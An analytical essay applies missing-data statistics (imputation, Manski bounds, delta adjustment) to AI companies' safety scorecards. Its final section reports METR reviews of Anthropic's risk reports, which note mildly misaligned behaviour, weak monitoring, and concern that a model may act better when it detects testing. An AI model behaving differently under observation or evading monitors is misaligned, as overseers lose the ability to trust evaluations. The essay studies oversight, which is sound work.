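Standard versions also assume that values are missing at random (MAR), meaning that a silent company resembles a publishing company with the same observed scores. The JRC is fairly optimistic about this. Its slides cite research suggesting that multiple imputation is often unbiased even when the assumption fails, and note that one related method works well when indicators are strongly correlated. Multiple imputation can work in this way if the observed indicators explain most of why companies are silent, but it fails when companies hide results because they are bad, as in the earlier invented case of 100 companies. Making more draws does not fix this, because each one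 repeats the same assumption. An analyst can shift the estimates for silent companies down or up to allow for it, but must use information from outside the data to decide how far.

### The case for and against estimating

Opponents of estimating blank scores object that it invents evidence. When AI Lab Watch's founder, Zach Stein-Perlman, announced a redesigned scorecard in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, one reader liked the breakdown of each company's stance but called it "silly to give a score based on guesswork". Stein-Perlman was not happy with the numbers either, but thought them much better than nothing because a more cautious format would lose real information. They were discussing judgement-based scores in general, but the reader's objection is stronger when there is no evidence behind a score. A published grade can damage a named company, which might reasonably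 ask what it had done to deserve that grade.

Estimates can also make a company that doesn't publish look better than it is. If an assessor fills in its blanks using data from companies that do publish, it gets credit for practices that only those companies have shown. Its rivals take on the burden of disclosure, and their data raises its score.

The argument for estimating is that scoring a blank zero or leaving it out also requires an assumption, and an explicit estimate at least gives critics something to check. A broader reason comes from the OECD handbook, which advises index-makers to choose indicators for what is desirable to measure rather than for what is available. An assessor who refuses to estimate anything will tend to drop the important practices that companies hide.

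The handbook also quotes a warning by Rubin and the statistician Arthur Dempster that imputation is "both seductive and dangerous". It is seductive because the filled-in data look complete, and dangerous because the same procedure is used for trivial gaps and for gaps that badly bias the result. The handbook recommends choosing a method based on the type of data, how much is missing, and which units and indicators the gaps affect. Index-makers should document the method, measure the reliability of each imputed value, and show how the treatment of missing data affects scores and ranks.

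The handbook also allows proxies if index-makers check how well they track what they stand in for. The Future of Life Institute uses companies' assessments of cybersecurity risks as a proxy for the security of model weights, but it cannot check how well this proxy works because it has no data on the protections themselves.

The objections to imputation in AI scorecards are strongest when the assessor publishes a single filled-in grade. They are weaker when the assessor publishes a range next to the observed score and notes how much of the score rests on evidence. A reader could then see that one company earned a C on nearly complete evidence and another on half the evidence. This would be less convenient than a league table, and some companies' ranges would overlap too much for the assessor to rank them.

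### When an ESG rater changed its rule

Ratings of companies' environmental, social and governance (ESG) performance face the same problem because they also depend on what companies disclose. Refinitiv, a large provider of these ratings, changed its treatment of blanks in 2020. According to *Do Firms Care About ESG Ratings?* (2024), a company used to receive half of the maximum score for data it had not disclosed, but under the new rule it received zero. Refinitiv also applied the change to past scores, and companies' positions shifted according to how much they reported.

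A simplified example shows how large the effect can be. Company A discloses 60% of the items and averages 0.7 out of 1 on them. Company B discloses 95% and averages 0.5 on those.

| Rule for undisclosed items | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Half marks | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Zero | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| Leave out | 0.70 | 0.50 |

Company A leads under two of the rules and trails under the third, although neither company has done anything differently. The rule also affects research, since anyone who used Refinitiv's ratings to study the years before 2020 could get different results depending on when they downloaded the data. An AI scorecard that changed its rule would need to publish old and new results side by side, or readers would mistake the revision for a change in safety.

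Scoring blanks as zero creates a further problem for investors. *Environmental, Social, Governance scores and the Missing pillar* (2022) warns that investors who exclude companies with low ESG scores may reject some only because information is missing. The paper proposes adding a fourth component, M for missing. In Refinitiv's data, the extended scores were more strongly related to companies' financial risk than the original scores. Gaps in disclosure may therefore be informative, even if they are a poor guide to ESG merit. An AI scorecard could likewise report the share of missing evidence separately, so that readers can decide what to infer from it.

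Penalising companies for non-disclosure does not ensure that what they disclose describes real performance. *Uncovering ESG Ratings* (Ferro, 2025) used machine learning to reproduce the ratings of LSEG, the London Stock Exchange Group, which now owns Refinitiv. LSEG penalises companies that do not disclose material data, yet about 60% of the score depended on promises and only about 40% on past performance. A rule that scores every blank as zero will reward a company for filling a blank with a plan.

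### The Global Health Security Index

The Global Health Security Index is a rare example of a public-evidence assessment that can be compared with what happened next. The Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, working with the Economist Intelligence Unit, released it in October 2019, a few months before the COVID-19 pandemic. It rated 195 countries on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. Its researchers relied on public sources and generally gave no credit for a capacity if they found no evidence of it there. The United States ranked first and the United Kingdom second.

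In 2020 Enoch Abbey and colleagues reported in *PLOS ONE* that the Index did not predict how well OECD countries responded to COVID-19. Another paper that year, in the *Journal of Infection*, found that the Index did predict the burden of the disease but "in the opposite direction", with more reported deaths in countries that scored higher.

Those comparisons also had missing data, because a country that cannot detect outbreaks well will miss many deaths. Suppose a country with a score of 80 has 100 deaths per 100,000 people and records 95% of them, while a country with a score of 30 has 200 and records 25%. The reported rates are 95 and 50, so the better-prepared country appears to have almost twice the death rate of the other when its true rate is half as high. Age distorts the comparison in the same direction, because COVID-19 mostly killed older people and high-scoring countries tend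 to have older populations.

Jorge Ledesma and colleagues corrected for both problems in *BMJ Global Health* in 2023. They used estimates of excess deaths (deaths above the normal number), adjusted for each country's age structure, and allowed for national income. After these corrections, countries with higher scores tended to have lower mortality. Jennifer Nuzzo, a member of the team, had helped to lead the Index and so had an interest in the result, but the corrections address real flaws in the earlier work. The United States still did much worse than its first place in the Index suggested.

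The later result is some evidence that a scorecard can be useful even if it gives no credit for undocumented capacity, but it does not show that scoring blanks as zero was the best rule. Governments that can run a good health system are probably also better at publishing plans and statistics, so a count of documents might predict deaths fairly well however the blanks were scored. A proper test would rescore the same countries under several rules and compare each version with the corrected deaths. To run this test on AI companies, assessors would first need a measure of harm that did not depend on how much each company reported.

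## How far could unseen safety work move the scores?

Assessors can work out how much a missing score could matter without guessing it. They calculate a company's composite score twice, first giving its unobserved practice the lowest possible grade and then the highest. The full score must lie between these two results, which statisticians call bounds. In the AI Safety Index, one unseen domain could change which company ranks first, but it could not move Meta above Anthropic or OpenAI.

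### The lowest and highest possible scores

The economist Charles Manski began formal work on such bounds in 1989. Manski (2003), in *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions*, gives the general result for an average with missing values. If every missing value must lie between two known limits, the lowest possible average comes from setting them all to the lower limit, and the highest from setting them all to the upper one. On a scorecard where unseen practice deserves a share w of the weight, s is the score for observed practice, and grades run from 0 to 4.3:

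(1 − w)s ≤ full score ≤ (1 − w)s + 4.3w

The range is 4.3w wide for every company. It holds whatever the reason for the missing evidence, so the assessor does not need to know whether a company is hiding good work, bad work or nothing.

If we again assume that the security of model weights deserves a seventh domain, weighted equally with the other six, then w = 1/7. Anthropic's lowest possible score is 6/7 × 2.66 = 2.28, and its highest is 2.28 + 4.3/7 = 2.89. The table shows the same calculation for all nine companies and the ranks each could hold.

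| Company | Published score | Lowest | Highest | Possible ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 2.28 | 2.89 | 1 to 3 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 1.95 | 2.57 | 1 to 3 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 1.72 | 2.34 | 1 to 4 |
| Meta | 1.32 | 1.13 | 1.75 | 3 to 7 |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | 0.75 | 1.37 | 4 to 9 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | 0.75 | 1.36 | 4 to 9 |
| xAI | 0.65 | 0.56 | 1.17 | 4 to 9 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | 0.40 | 1.02 | 5 to 9 |
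| Mistral | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.90 | 5 to 9 |

The companies with the lowest scores could gain the most from unseen work. Mistral could rise by 0.57 but fall by only 0.05, because its published score is already close to zero. Anthropic could rise by 0.23 and fall by 0.38.

More evidence of the same kind would not narrow these ranges. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, distinguishes statistical imprecision, which shrinks as the sample grows, from identification problems, which remain however large the sample is and can be reduced only with better data. If the Future of Life Institute doubled its panel of reviewers or rated twenty companies, Anthropic's range would still be 0.61 wide, because none of the new grades would concern Anthropic's security.

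In 1954 the statisticians William Cochran, Frederick Mosteller and John Tukey suggested a similar worst-case calculation for surveys in which some people do not respond. By 1977 Cochran had decided that the possible errors it gave were too large to be useful. Jiang and Ding (2018), in *Using Missing Types to Improve Partial Identification*, also find that bounds are often too wide to be informative, and look for extra information to tighten them. Whether a range is too wide depends on the question. A range of 0.61 is too wide to separate Z.ai from Alibaba Cloud but narrow enough to separate Anthropic from Meta.

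### Which rankings are certain?

Company A certainly ranks above company B if A's lowest possible score is higher than B's highest:

(1 − w)(sA − sB) > 4.3w

With w = 1/7, A's published lead must be more than 4.3/6 = 0.72 for A to stay ahead whatever the two security grades are. Anthropic leads Meta by 1.34, so it would stay ahead even if its security deserved an F and Meta's an A+. It leads OpenAI by only 0.38, so an F for Anthropic's security and an A+ for OpenAI's would put OpenAI ahead by 2.57 to 2.28.

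Nine companies make 36 pairs, and the order of 19 of them is certain. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each rank above all of the bottom five. Anthropic and OpenAI also rank above Meta, and Meta ranks above DeepSeek and Mistral. Google DeepMind's lead over Meta, 0.69, is just below the threshold. The order is uncertain within the top three and within the bottom five.

These results depend on w, and readers may disagree about how much weight unseen practice deserves. An assessor can instead report the weight at which each order stops being certain. Setting the two sides of the condition equal and solving for w gives:

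w = gap / (gap + 4.3)

| Order | Published gap | Certain if unseen practice deserves less than |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai above Alibaba Cloud | 0.01 | 0.2% |
| OpenAI above Google DeepMind | 0.27 | 6% |
| Anthropic above OpenAI | 0.38 | 8% |
| Anthropic above Google DeepMind | 0.65 | 13% |
| Google DeepMind above Meta | 0.69 | 14% |
| OpenAI above Meta | 0.96 | 18% |
| Anthropic above Meta | 1.34 | 24% |
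| Anthropic above Mistral | 2.33 | 35% |

If unseen practice gets 5% of the weight, Anthropic is certain to belong above OpenAI, but at 10% it no longer is. If security and safety culture each deserved a domain of their own, unseen practice would get 2/8 of the weight, or 25%, and Anthropic's lead over Meta would also be uncertain. At 50% no ranking is certain, because a company with a perfect published score might only tie with one that scored zero.

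Manski recommends a rule called minimax regret for people who must choose without knowing which possibility is true. They work out the most they could lose with each option, compared with the best choice, and pick the option where that figure is smallest. Suppose a business wants to buy from the safer of Anthropic and OpenAI. The most it could lose is 2.57 − 2.28 = 0.29 points if it picks Anthropic and 2.89 − 1.95 = 0.94 if it picks OpenAI, so the rule favours Anthropic. When two companies have the same share of unseen practice, the rule always favours the one with the higher published score, so the published ranking can still help a buyer even when the bounds are wide.

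### Narrowing the range with assumptions

Few people would believe that Anthropic's security deserves an F while OpenAI's deserves an A+. An assessor can rule out such cases by stating an assumption about unseen work and recalculating the bounds.

One possible assumption is that a company's unseen work is no better than its seen work, which is natural to suspect because companies like to publish what they are proud of. Under this assumption, the unseen score is at most s, so the full score can be no higher than the published score.

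A milder assumption is that a company's unseen work would score within one full grade (1.0 points) of its seen work. Its full score can then differ from its published score by at most 0.14 points (w × 1.0). The range is narrower for the bottom five companies because their unseen work cannot score below zero.

| Company | Unseen work no better than seen | Unseen work within one grade of seen |
|---|---|---|
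| Anthropic | 2.28 to 2.66 | 2.52 to 2.80 |
| OpenAI | 1.95 to 2.28 | 2.14 to 2.42 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.72 to 2.01 | 1.87 to 2.15 |
| Meta | 1.13 to 1.32 | 1.18 to 1.46 |
| Z.ai | 0.75 to 0.88 | 0.75 to 1.02 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.75 to 0.87 | 0.75 to 1.01 |
| xAI | 0.56 to 0.65 | 0.56 to 0.79 |
| DeepSeek | 0.40 to 0.47 | 0.40 to 0.61 |
| Mistral | 0.28 to 0.33 | 0.28 to 0.47 |
| Certain orders, out of 36 | 33 | 30 |

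Assuming that unseen work is no better than seen work makes 33 orders certain, compared with 19 before. Anthropic's lowest possible score now equals OpenAI's highest, 2.28, so at worst Anthropic would tie with OpenAI. But the assumption has this effect mainly because it sets a low limit on the scores of companies that publish little. Mistral's security, for example, can deserve at most 0.33, an F, because that is the score for the rest of its published record. The assumption would most underrate a company that guards its secrets well but publishes few reports.

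Under the one-grade assumption, Anthropic's lead over OpenAI is certain, but OpenAI's lead over Google DeepMind is not. The earlier test on the 54 domain grades provides a rough check on this assumption. In that test, 49 grades were within one point of the company's average in the other five domains. The five exceptions, which differed by up to 1.5 points, were the low grades of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta for existential safety, and the high grades of Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud for current harms. The test cannot show whether unseen work is worse than seen work, because a company's grades will always fall on both sides of its own average.

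An assessor could also assume that companies with better visible practice are, on average, no worse in their unseen practice. In his 2003 book, Manski calls such assumptions monotone instrumental variables. If this one holds for Anthropic and OpenAI, Anthropic's unseen score is at least as high as OpenAI's, and its full lead is at least 6/7 × 0.38 = 0.33. The order is then certain at any weight on unseen work below 100%. Each company's range is as wide as before and the two still overlap, but the overlap is misleading because the assumption rules out a low score for Anthropic together with a high one for OpenAI.

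The assumption is only about averages, so it could be true of AI companies in general and false of these two. It does well in the graded domains. Across all pairs of companies in each domain, the company with the better average in the other domains received the lower grade in only 9 of 216 comparisons. However, five of those nine were in current harms, where much of the evidence comes from outsiders' benchmarks and incident reports. Meta, for example, averaged far higher than Z.ai in the other domains but received a D- for current harms, while Z.ai received a C-. In domains that depend more on companies' own documents, a company that writes good reports may do well in all of them for that reason alone. The assumption may therefore be least reliable for work that leaves no documents.

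If unseen work is both no better than seen work and within one grade of it, the order is certain for 35 of the 36 pairs of companies, all except Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. But the two assumptions are less likely to hold together than either is alone. The more an analyst assumes to reach a firmer result, the less reason others have to believe it. Manski calls this trade-off the Law of Decreasing Credibility.

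The scorecard's data cannot settle which assumptions to accept because, as Manski shows, no observed data can refute an assumption that concerns only the missing values. Data can sometimes refute a claim about the observed and missing values together. For example, Anthropic's lowest possible score of 2.28 refutes the claim that no AI company deserves more than 2.0 overall, at least for readers who accept the weights.

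Better evidence can narrow the range with less loss of credibility, and several incomplete sources together may narrow it more than any one of them alone. Manski gives an example in which three doctors' records put the survival rate for a treatment at 40% to 70%, 20% to 60%, and 50% to 100%. If the true rate is the same for all three doctors' patients, it must lie in all three ranges, so it is between 50% and 60%. Similarly, a security audit might show that a company deserves at least a C for protecting its weights, while a leaked report might show that it deserves no more than a B. Together they would put its security score between 2.0 and 3.0 and reduce the width of the range for its full score from 0.61 to 0.14. This works only if the audit and the report measure the same thing and both limits are right.

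Publishing a single score without a range is also a choice about assumptions. Manski criticises researchers who cannot estimate what they care about and instead estimate something narrower precisely, comparing them to the drunk who looks for his keys under a lamppost because the light is better there. An assessor who leaves out security and reports 2.66 has an exact answer about Anthropic's visible practice. Readers who want to know how safe the company is would learn more from the range 2.28 to 2.89, though it is less precise.

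### Delta adjustment in clinical trials

Bounds don't show which of the possible scores are likely. Medical researchers have developed a method for exploring the cases between the bounds, because patients often drop out of trials or fail to return questionnaires. The usual analysis assumes that results are missing at random (MAR), meaning that a patient who drops out resembles one who stays and has the same observed history. This assumption may be wrong if patients leave because they feel worse.

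The error can be serious. In *Sensitivity Analyses for Missing in Repeatedly Measured Outcome Data*, Troendle, Sur and colleagues (2025) simulated trials of a coaching programme meant to increase walking. They gave the coaching no effect and let about 20% of the step counts go missing in a way that depended on the counts themselves. The standard analysis still showed a statistically significant effect in 14% of the trials, nearly three times the expected 5%.

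Researchers therefore check how much their conclusions depend on the MAR assumption. They estimate the missing values as if the assumption were true, then shift the estimates up or down by a fixed amount, the sensitivity parameter delta (δ), and repeat the analysis. A delta of zero gives the ordinary MAR result. The tipping point is the smallest delta that changes the conclusion.

Mason, Gomes and colleagues (2017) give a simple example in *Development of a practical approach to expert elicitation for randomised controlled trials*. They compare two emergency treatments for a burst aorta, the body's main artery: open surgery and repair from inside the artery. They measure quality of life on a scale where 1 is perfect health and 0 is death.

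| | Repair from inside | Open surgery |
|---|---|---|
| Average among patients who returned the questionnaire | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Share who did not return it | 18% | 24% |
| Delta for those patients | −0.01 | −0.05 |
| Adjusted average | 0.758 | 0.678 |

Each adjusted average is the observed average plus the missing share times delta. The advantage of repair from inside grows from 0.07 to 0.08 because the example assumes that the patients who did not respond did worse after open surgery.

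The calculation for a scorecard has the same form. If a company's unseen score is its published score plus delta, then u = s + δ, and:

full score = (1 − w)s + w(s + δ) = s + wδ

A delta shared by two companies cancels out of the comparison, as before, only if the same share of each company's practice is unseen. When the shares differ, the delta can reverse the companies' order. Suppose company A scores 2.1 with 40% of its practice unseen, and company B scores 2.0 with 10% unseen. If unseen work at both is a third of a point worse than seen work, A's score falls by 0.13 and B's by 0.03, and they tie. Any larger shortfall puts B ahead. An assessor who knows only that unseen work is worse than seen work across the industry therefore already has a reason to doubt A's lead.

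For yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats, adding a fixed amount to the probability could push it below 0% or above 100%. *Analyses of Sensitivity to the Missing-at-Random Assumption Using Multiple Imputation*, which deals with missing HIV results in a health survey, adds delta to the log-odds instead. If MAR implies a 50% chance that a silent company has such a programme, a delta of −1 lowers the chance to 27%, and a delta of +1 raises it to 73%.

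### Tipping points in the AI Safety Index

As calculated earlier, OpenAI overtakes Anthropic only if its unseen score is more than 2.28 points higher. Its delta must then exceed Anthropic's by more than the published lead divided by w, which is 0.38 × 7 = 2.66. (These figures match the two companies' published scores only by coincidence.)

Excellent security alone would not put OpenAI ahead of Anthropic. If Anthropic's security were as good as the rest of its work, at 2.66, OpenAI's security would need to score above 4.94, and the scale stops at 4.3. Even with an A+, OpenAI could overtake Anthropic only if Anthropic's security scored below 2.02, roughly a C. The order would therefore change only if both companies' security were very different from their visible work, in opposite directions.

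The graded domains give some idea of how large such differences usually are. In the earlier test on existential safety, Anthropic scored 1.50 points below its predicted score and OpenAI 0.96 below, a shift of 0.54 in OpenAI's favour. For each pair of companies next to each other in the ranking, the table compares the tipping point with the largest shift towards the lower-ranked company in any of the six domains.

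| Pair | Published lead | Tipping point (difference in delta) | Largest shift in a graded domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI | 0.38 | 2.66 | 0.54 |
| OpenAI and Google DeepMind | 0.27 | 1.89 | 0.18 |
| Google DeepMind and Meta | 0.69 | 4.83 | 0.72 |
| Meta and Z.ai | 0.44 | 3.08 | 1.78 |
| Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.70 |
| Alibaba Cloud and xAI | 0.22 | 1.54 | 1.12 |
| xAI and DeepSeek | 0.18 | 1.26 | 1.10 |
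| DeepSeek and Mistral | 0.14 | 0.98 | 0.14 |

If the unseen domain behaved like the most unfavourable graded one, only Z.ai's lead over Alibaba Cloud would disappear. xAI's lead over DeepSeek could go either way, because the letter grades don't show differences of several tenths of a point. The top four look much more secure than they did under the worst-case bounds. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI would survive a shift nearly five times as large as any in the graded domains.

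The leading companies' letter grades are far more fragile than their order. The Future of Life Institute stresses that no company scored above a C+, but Anthropic would reach a B- (2.7) if its unseen score were at least 2.94, only 0.28 above its published score. OpenAI would move from a C to a C+ with an unseen score of 2.42, just 0.14 above its published score. The institute itself listed OpenAI's 2.28 as a C in its table of results and as a C+ in the accompanying text.

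### Choosing a plausible delta

A tipping point is useful only if someone can judge whether a delta of that size is plausible. Trial researchers differ in how they do this. In *Effects of the Digital App*, a report on an app for people with mild cognitive impairment, the researchers raised and lowered the estimated values until the result lost statistical significance or the shift became clinically implausible. *Statistical analysis plan for the COMPARE trial*, for a trial of speech therapies, commits the team to calling the result equivocal if a plausible delta could overturn it. *A pragmatic workflow for handling missing PROM data in registry studies* recommends comparing the tipping point with the smallest difference that matters to patients rather than a fixed cut-off. For a scorecard, the equivalent might be the smallest difference in security that would change which company a government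 trusted with sensitive work.

Many researchers choose a delta without explaining why. *A review of the use of controlled multiple imputation* (Tan, Cro and colleagues, 2021) covered 1,267 trials that two leading medical journals published between 2014 and 2019. Only nine used delta in this way for their main outcome, and only two of those gave a reason for the values they chose. One of the two tried 48 scenarios. The review also covered trials that estimated missing results by assuming that patients who left one treatment group then fared like those in another. Of 14 trials that used either method to check their main result, 12 reached a similar conclusion and two a different one. That is reassuring about those trials, but a check with a small delta will nearly always agree with the original analysis.

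Experts can supply a delta if they know something about the people or companies that did not respond. Mason and colleagues built an online questionnaire for this, using an example from a trial called IMPROVE. It described three fictional patients, Alfred, Bill and Chris. Alfred had open surgery and returned his form, so the experts knew his score. Bill was like Alfred in every recorded way but did not return his form. Chris did not return his form either, and he was assigned to repair from inside the artery instead of open surgery. Experts moved sliders to show what scores they expected for Bill and Chris and how sure they were. The questionnaire took about 20 minutes in a pilot.

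The researchers invited 46 surgeons, nurses and trial coordinators, and 26 completed the exercise. On average, these experts expected the silent patients to have a lower quality of life, but they were very unsure how much lower. With their views included, the estimated benefit of repair from inside rose from 0.062 to 0.076. The 95% interval nearly doubled in width, from (−0.005, 0.130) to (−0.054, 0.198), because it now included the experts' uncertainty about the silent patients.

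This approach avoids some weaknesses of a plain tipping-point analysis. Mason and colleagues point out that such an analysis treats each delta as known exactly, doesn't show which values are more likely, and often relies on people judging plausibility after they have seen the result. An AI assessor could ask for experts' views before publishing any scores, so that nobody could adjust a delta to protect a favourite company.

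Suppose, as an invented example, that experts expect unseen work to match seen work on average, with a standard deviation of 1.0 for each company's delta. If the deltas are unrelated and follow a bell curve, the difference between two of them has a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41. Ignoring the ends of the grading scale, the chance that OpenAI belongs above Anthropic is about 3%, compared with about 9% for Google DeepMind above OpenAI and 48% for Alibaba Cloud above Z.ai. If the experts instead think that security is strong or weak across the whole industry, the deltas will tend to move together. With a correlation of 0.8, the chance that OpenAI belongs above Anthropic falls almost to zero. Assessors should therefore ask experts how companies compare with each other, as well as how good each one is.

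Finding the experts would be harder than in medicine. *A framework for extending trial design to facilitate missing data sensitivity analyses* defines them as people who know about the patients with missing results and how those patients were likely to have fared. Researchers on the POPPI trial identified 113 such clinicians, of whom 68 completed the exercise and 59 gave usable answers. Very few people have seen security work inside even two of the nine AI companies. Former employees, outside security testers and government evaluators know the most, but confidentiality agreements may stop them from answering, and some will have a grievance or a commercial interest. An expert without inside knowledge might repeat a company's public reputation, which would count the published evidence twice.

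Past cases where reviewers saw unpublished evidence could guide the choice of delta more directly, including its sign. Without such evidence, an assessor can report the tipping point and let readers judge whether it is plausible.

### Weights, grades and reviewers

Manski's bounds have a firmer basis in surveys than in scorecards. If 20% of people in a random sample do not answer a question, the share of missing answers is known. On a scorecard, the bounds remove the need to guess how good the unseen safety work is, but its weight is still a value judgement. A weight of one-seventh for security follows the Index's practice of weighting domains equally, but someone who thinks model theft is the greatest danger might choose a third. The gap in visible scores needed to be certain of two companies' order would then be 4.3 × (1/3)/(2/3) = 2.15, and only DeepSeek and Mistral would certainly rank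 below Anthropic.

The calculations also treat grades as measurements on an even scale, which they are not. The step from F to D- is worth 0.7 points, while the step from D- to D is worth 0.3, so a company with two D- grades averages 0.70 and ranks above a company with a D+ and an F, which averages 0.65. If every step counted equally, the second company would rank higher. Nobody has shown that the gap in safety between an F and a D- is more than twice the gap between a D- and a D.

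The maximum score also affects which rankings are certain. The Future of Life Institute's full report counts an A+ as 4.3, but its web page describes a simpler scale that ends with an A at 4.0. With a maximum of 4.0, the lead needed to make the order of two companies certain falls from 0.72 to 0.67, and Google DeepMind's lead of 0.69 over Meta becomes large enough. Since that certainty depends on which scale is used, their order is too close to call.

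Disagreement among reviewers adds a separate uncertainty, since a different panel might have graded the same evidence differently. If a different panel could move Anthropic's published score by 0.1 either way, its worst-case range would widen from 2.28–2.89 to 2.19–2.98. Adding reviewers would reduce this part of the uncertainty, while evidence about security would reduce the rest. The institute could publish the spread of grades in each domain without naming the reviewers, so that readers could see whether a company's score is uncertain because the experts disagree or because they have too little evidence.

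## What did reviewers find when companies showed them unpublished evidence?

Reviewers who have seen AI companies' unpublished evidence have mostly agreed with the companies that current models pose a low risk of catastrophe. But they have often found weaker monitoring or faster AI progress than the public record suggested. These reviews are the most direct test of how the public record misleads, although there are few of them, most concern Anthropic, and every company involved chose to take part.

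METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, carried out most of these reviews. Delta is the gap between a company's unseen work and what its visible work would predict. Because METR does not grade companies, its findings can suggest whether delta is positive or negative, but not how large it is.

### Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic's risk reports explain why it thinks its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. It has given METR fuller versions of these reports than it published, so METR could judge what the published versions left out.

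Anthropic's summer 2025 pilot report covered sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied an unredacted copy, a critique by its own stress-testing team, sample data from earlier tests, and interviews with key employees. METR also asked Anthropic to confirm a checklist of assumptions that METR's judgement would depend on, and asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report. METR could not publish the answers to the checklist.

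Anthropic decided what to redact from the public report but asked METR to comment publicly on those decisions. METR thought the redactions, which covered technical details such as how Anthropic trains its models and filters their training data, were small and justified. Only two redacted items mattered to METR's conclusions, and both supported Anthropic's case: an estimate of how far the effective computing power that went into Claude Opus 4 exceeded that of earlier models, and details of how Opus 4 differed from Opus 4.1. METR relied on redacted information when it agreed that the low risk extended to Opus 4.1, so public readers had slightly less reason for confidence than METR did.

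METR's main doubt came from the argument itself. It thought Opus 4 might reason towards goals its developers did not intend, in a kind of "instinctual" way that Anthropic's tests would not reveal. This slightly lowered its confidence, but METR still agreed that the risk was very low.

An earlier version of METR's review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones. The final version listed 3 and 9, partly because Anthropic had fixed some of the problems. These fixes improved the report, but someone who reads only the final documents can't tell how good Anthropic's reasoning was before an outsider checked it.

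In March 2026 METR (2026) reviewed a second sabotage report, on Claude Opus 4.6, again with access to an unredacted copy and other materials. It agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible" but considered several supporting claims weak. METR had noticed some mildly misaligned behaviour that Anthropic's alignment assessment, its set of tests for such behaviour, had missed, and suspected there was more. It also worried that the model might behave better when it could tell it was being tested.

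METR relied partly on public evidence. It wrote that it would have been less confident if people had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without major incidents. From its summary, the unpublished passages do not appear to have changed its conclusion much.

METR was more critical in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 and less capable models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), Anthropic shared an internal review of the report, some results from its monitoring for signs that AI was speeding up research, and details of a staff survey about using the model. METR also still had the fuller report from its March review, which included five passages missing from the public version.

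METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. The survey had too few participants and its answer options were too coarse, and METR had found in its own research that it is hard to get calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one. Counting a blank as zero on a scorecard usually hurts the company, but this choice probably helped Anthropic if a negative answer meant that the respondent did not think the model could do the work.

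METR said that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic if it had only had the report to go on. It agreed because its own tests, and the absence of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any key field, suggested that the model was not capable enough to pose a high risk. An assessor who judged the risk by the quality of Anthropic's argument, which METR found poorly documented, would therefore have been too pessimistic.

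The clearest evidence that the public record made Anthropic's safety practice look better than it was came in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the August 2026 report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but mainly because its models had limited capabilities, not because of its safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

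A company may withhold examples of weak monitoring because they are embarrassing or because they could show people or models how to avoid detection. An outside assessor can't tell which reasons apply, but either is enough to keep the examples out of the public record. These examples are missing not at random (MNAR), because companies are more likely to have a reason to hide failures than successes.

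Anthropic could have redacted the October review or vetoed its publication, but did neither. METR made only minor changes, which left its conclusions intact. The publication of such a critical review suggests that Anthropic does not suppress every unfavourable finding. But a company's power to veto reviews weakens the evidence from a series of them, because readers see only those the company allowed. The redaction and veto terms predate the broader access agreements of late 2026.

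### Just below a threshold

The August 2026 risk report also discussed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, for which Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic crosses the threshold when its models improve at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause of the speedup.

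*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares what Anthropic told the public with what it told METR. Anthropic said publicly that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of the leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

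The public statement was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate, but it left out how close that estimate was to the threshold. Statisticians call this coarsening, meaning that a reader learns only the range that contains a value. Someone who knew only that research was faster, but not twice as fast, could place the factor anywhere between 1 and 2. A guess at the midpoint, 1.5, would have been well below the 1.97 that METR calculated.

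METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. As in October, the private evidence increased concern about one issue without changing the overall conclusion about risk.

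### A report without most of its evidence

On the same day, METR published a much larger study of the pace of research at Anthropic. The study is about AI progress rather than safety practice, but it is the best-documented example of how redaction affects which findings the public sees.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the terms of METR's review. Between August 12 and October 29, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR accepted no payment but received free use of Anthropic's models. According to the article, Anthropic could turn down individual requests, and METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

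For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR kept control of its conclusions, while Anthropic could redact any non-public information. According to the opening statement, Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic described these redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted information. It listed the kinds of evidence it could not describe, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

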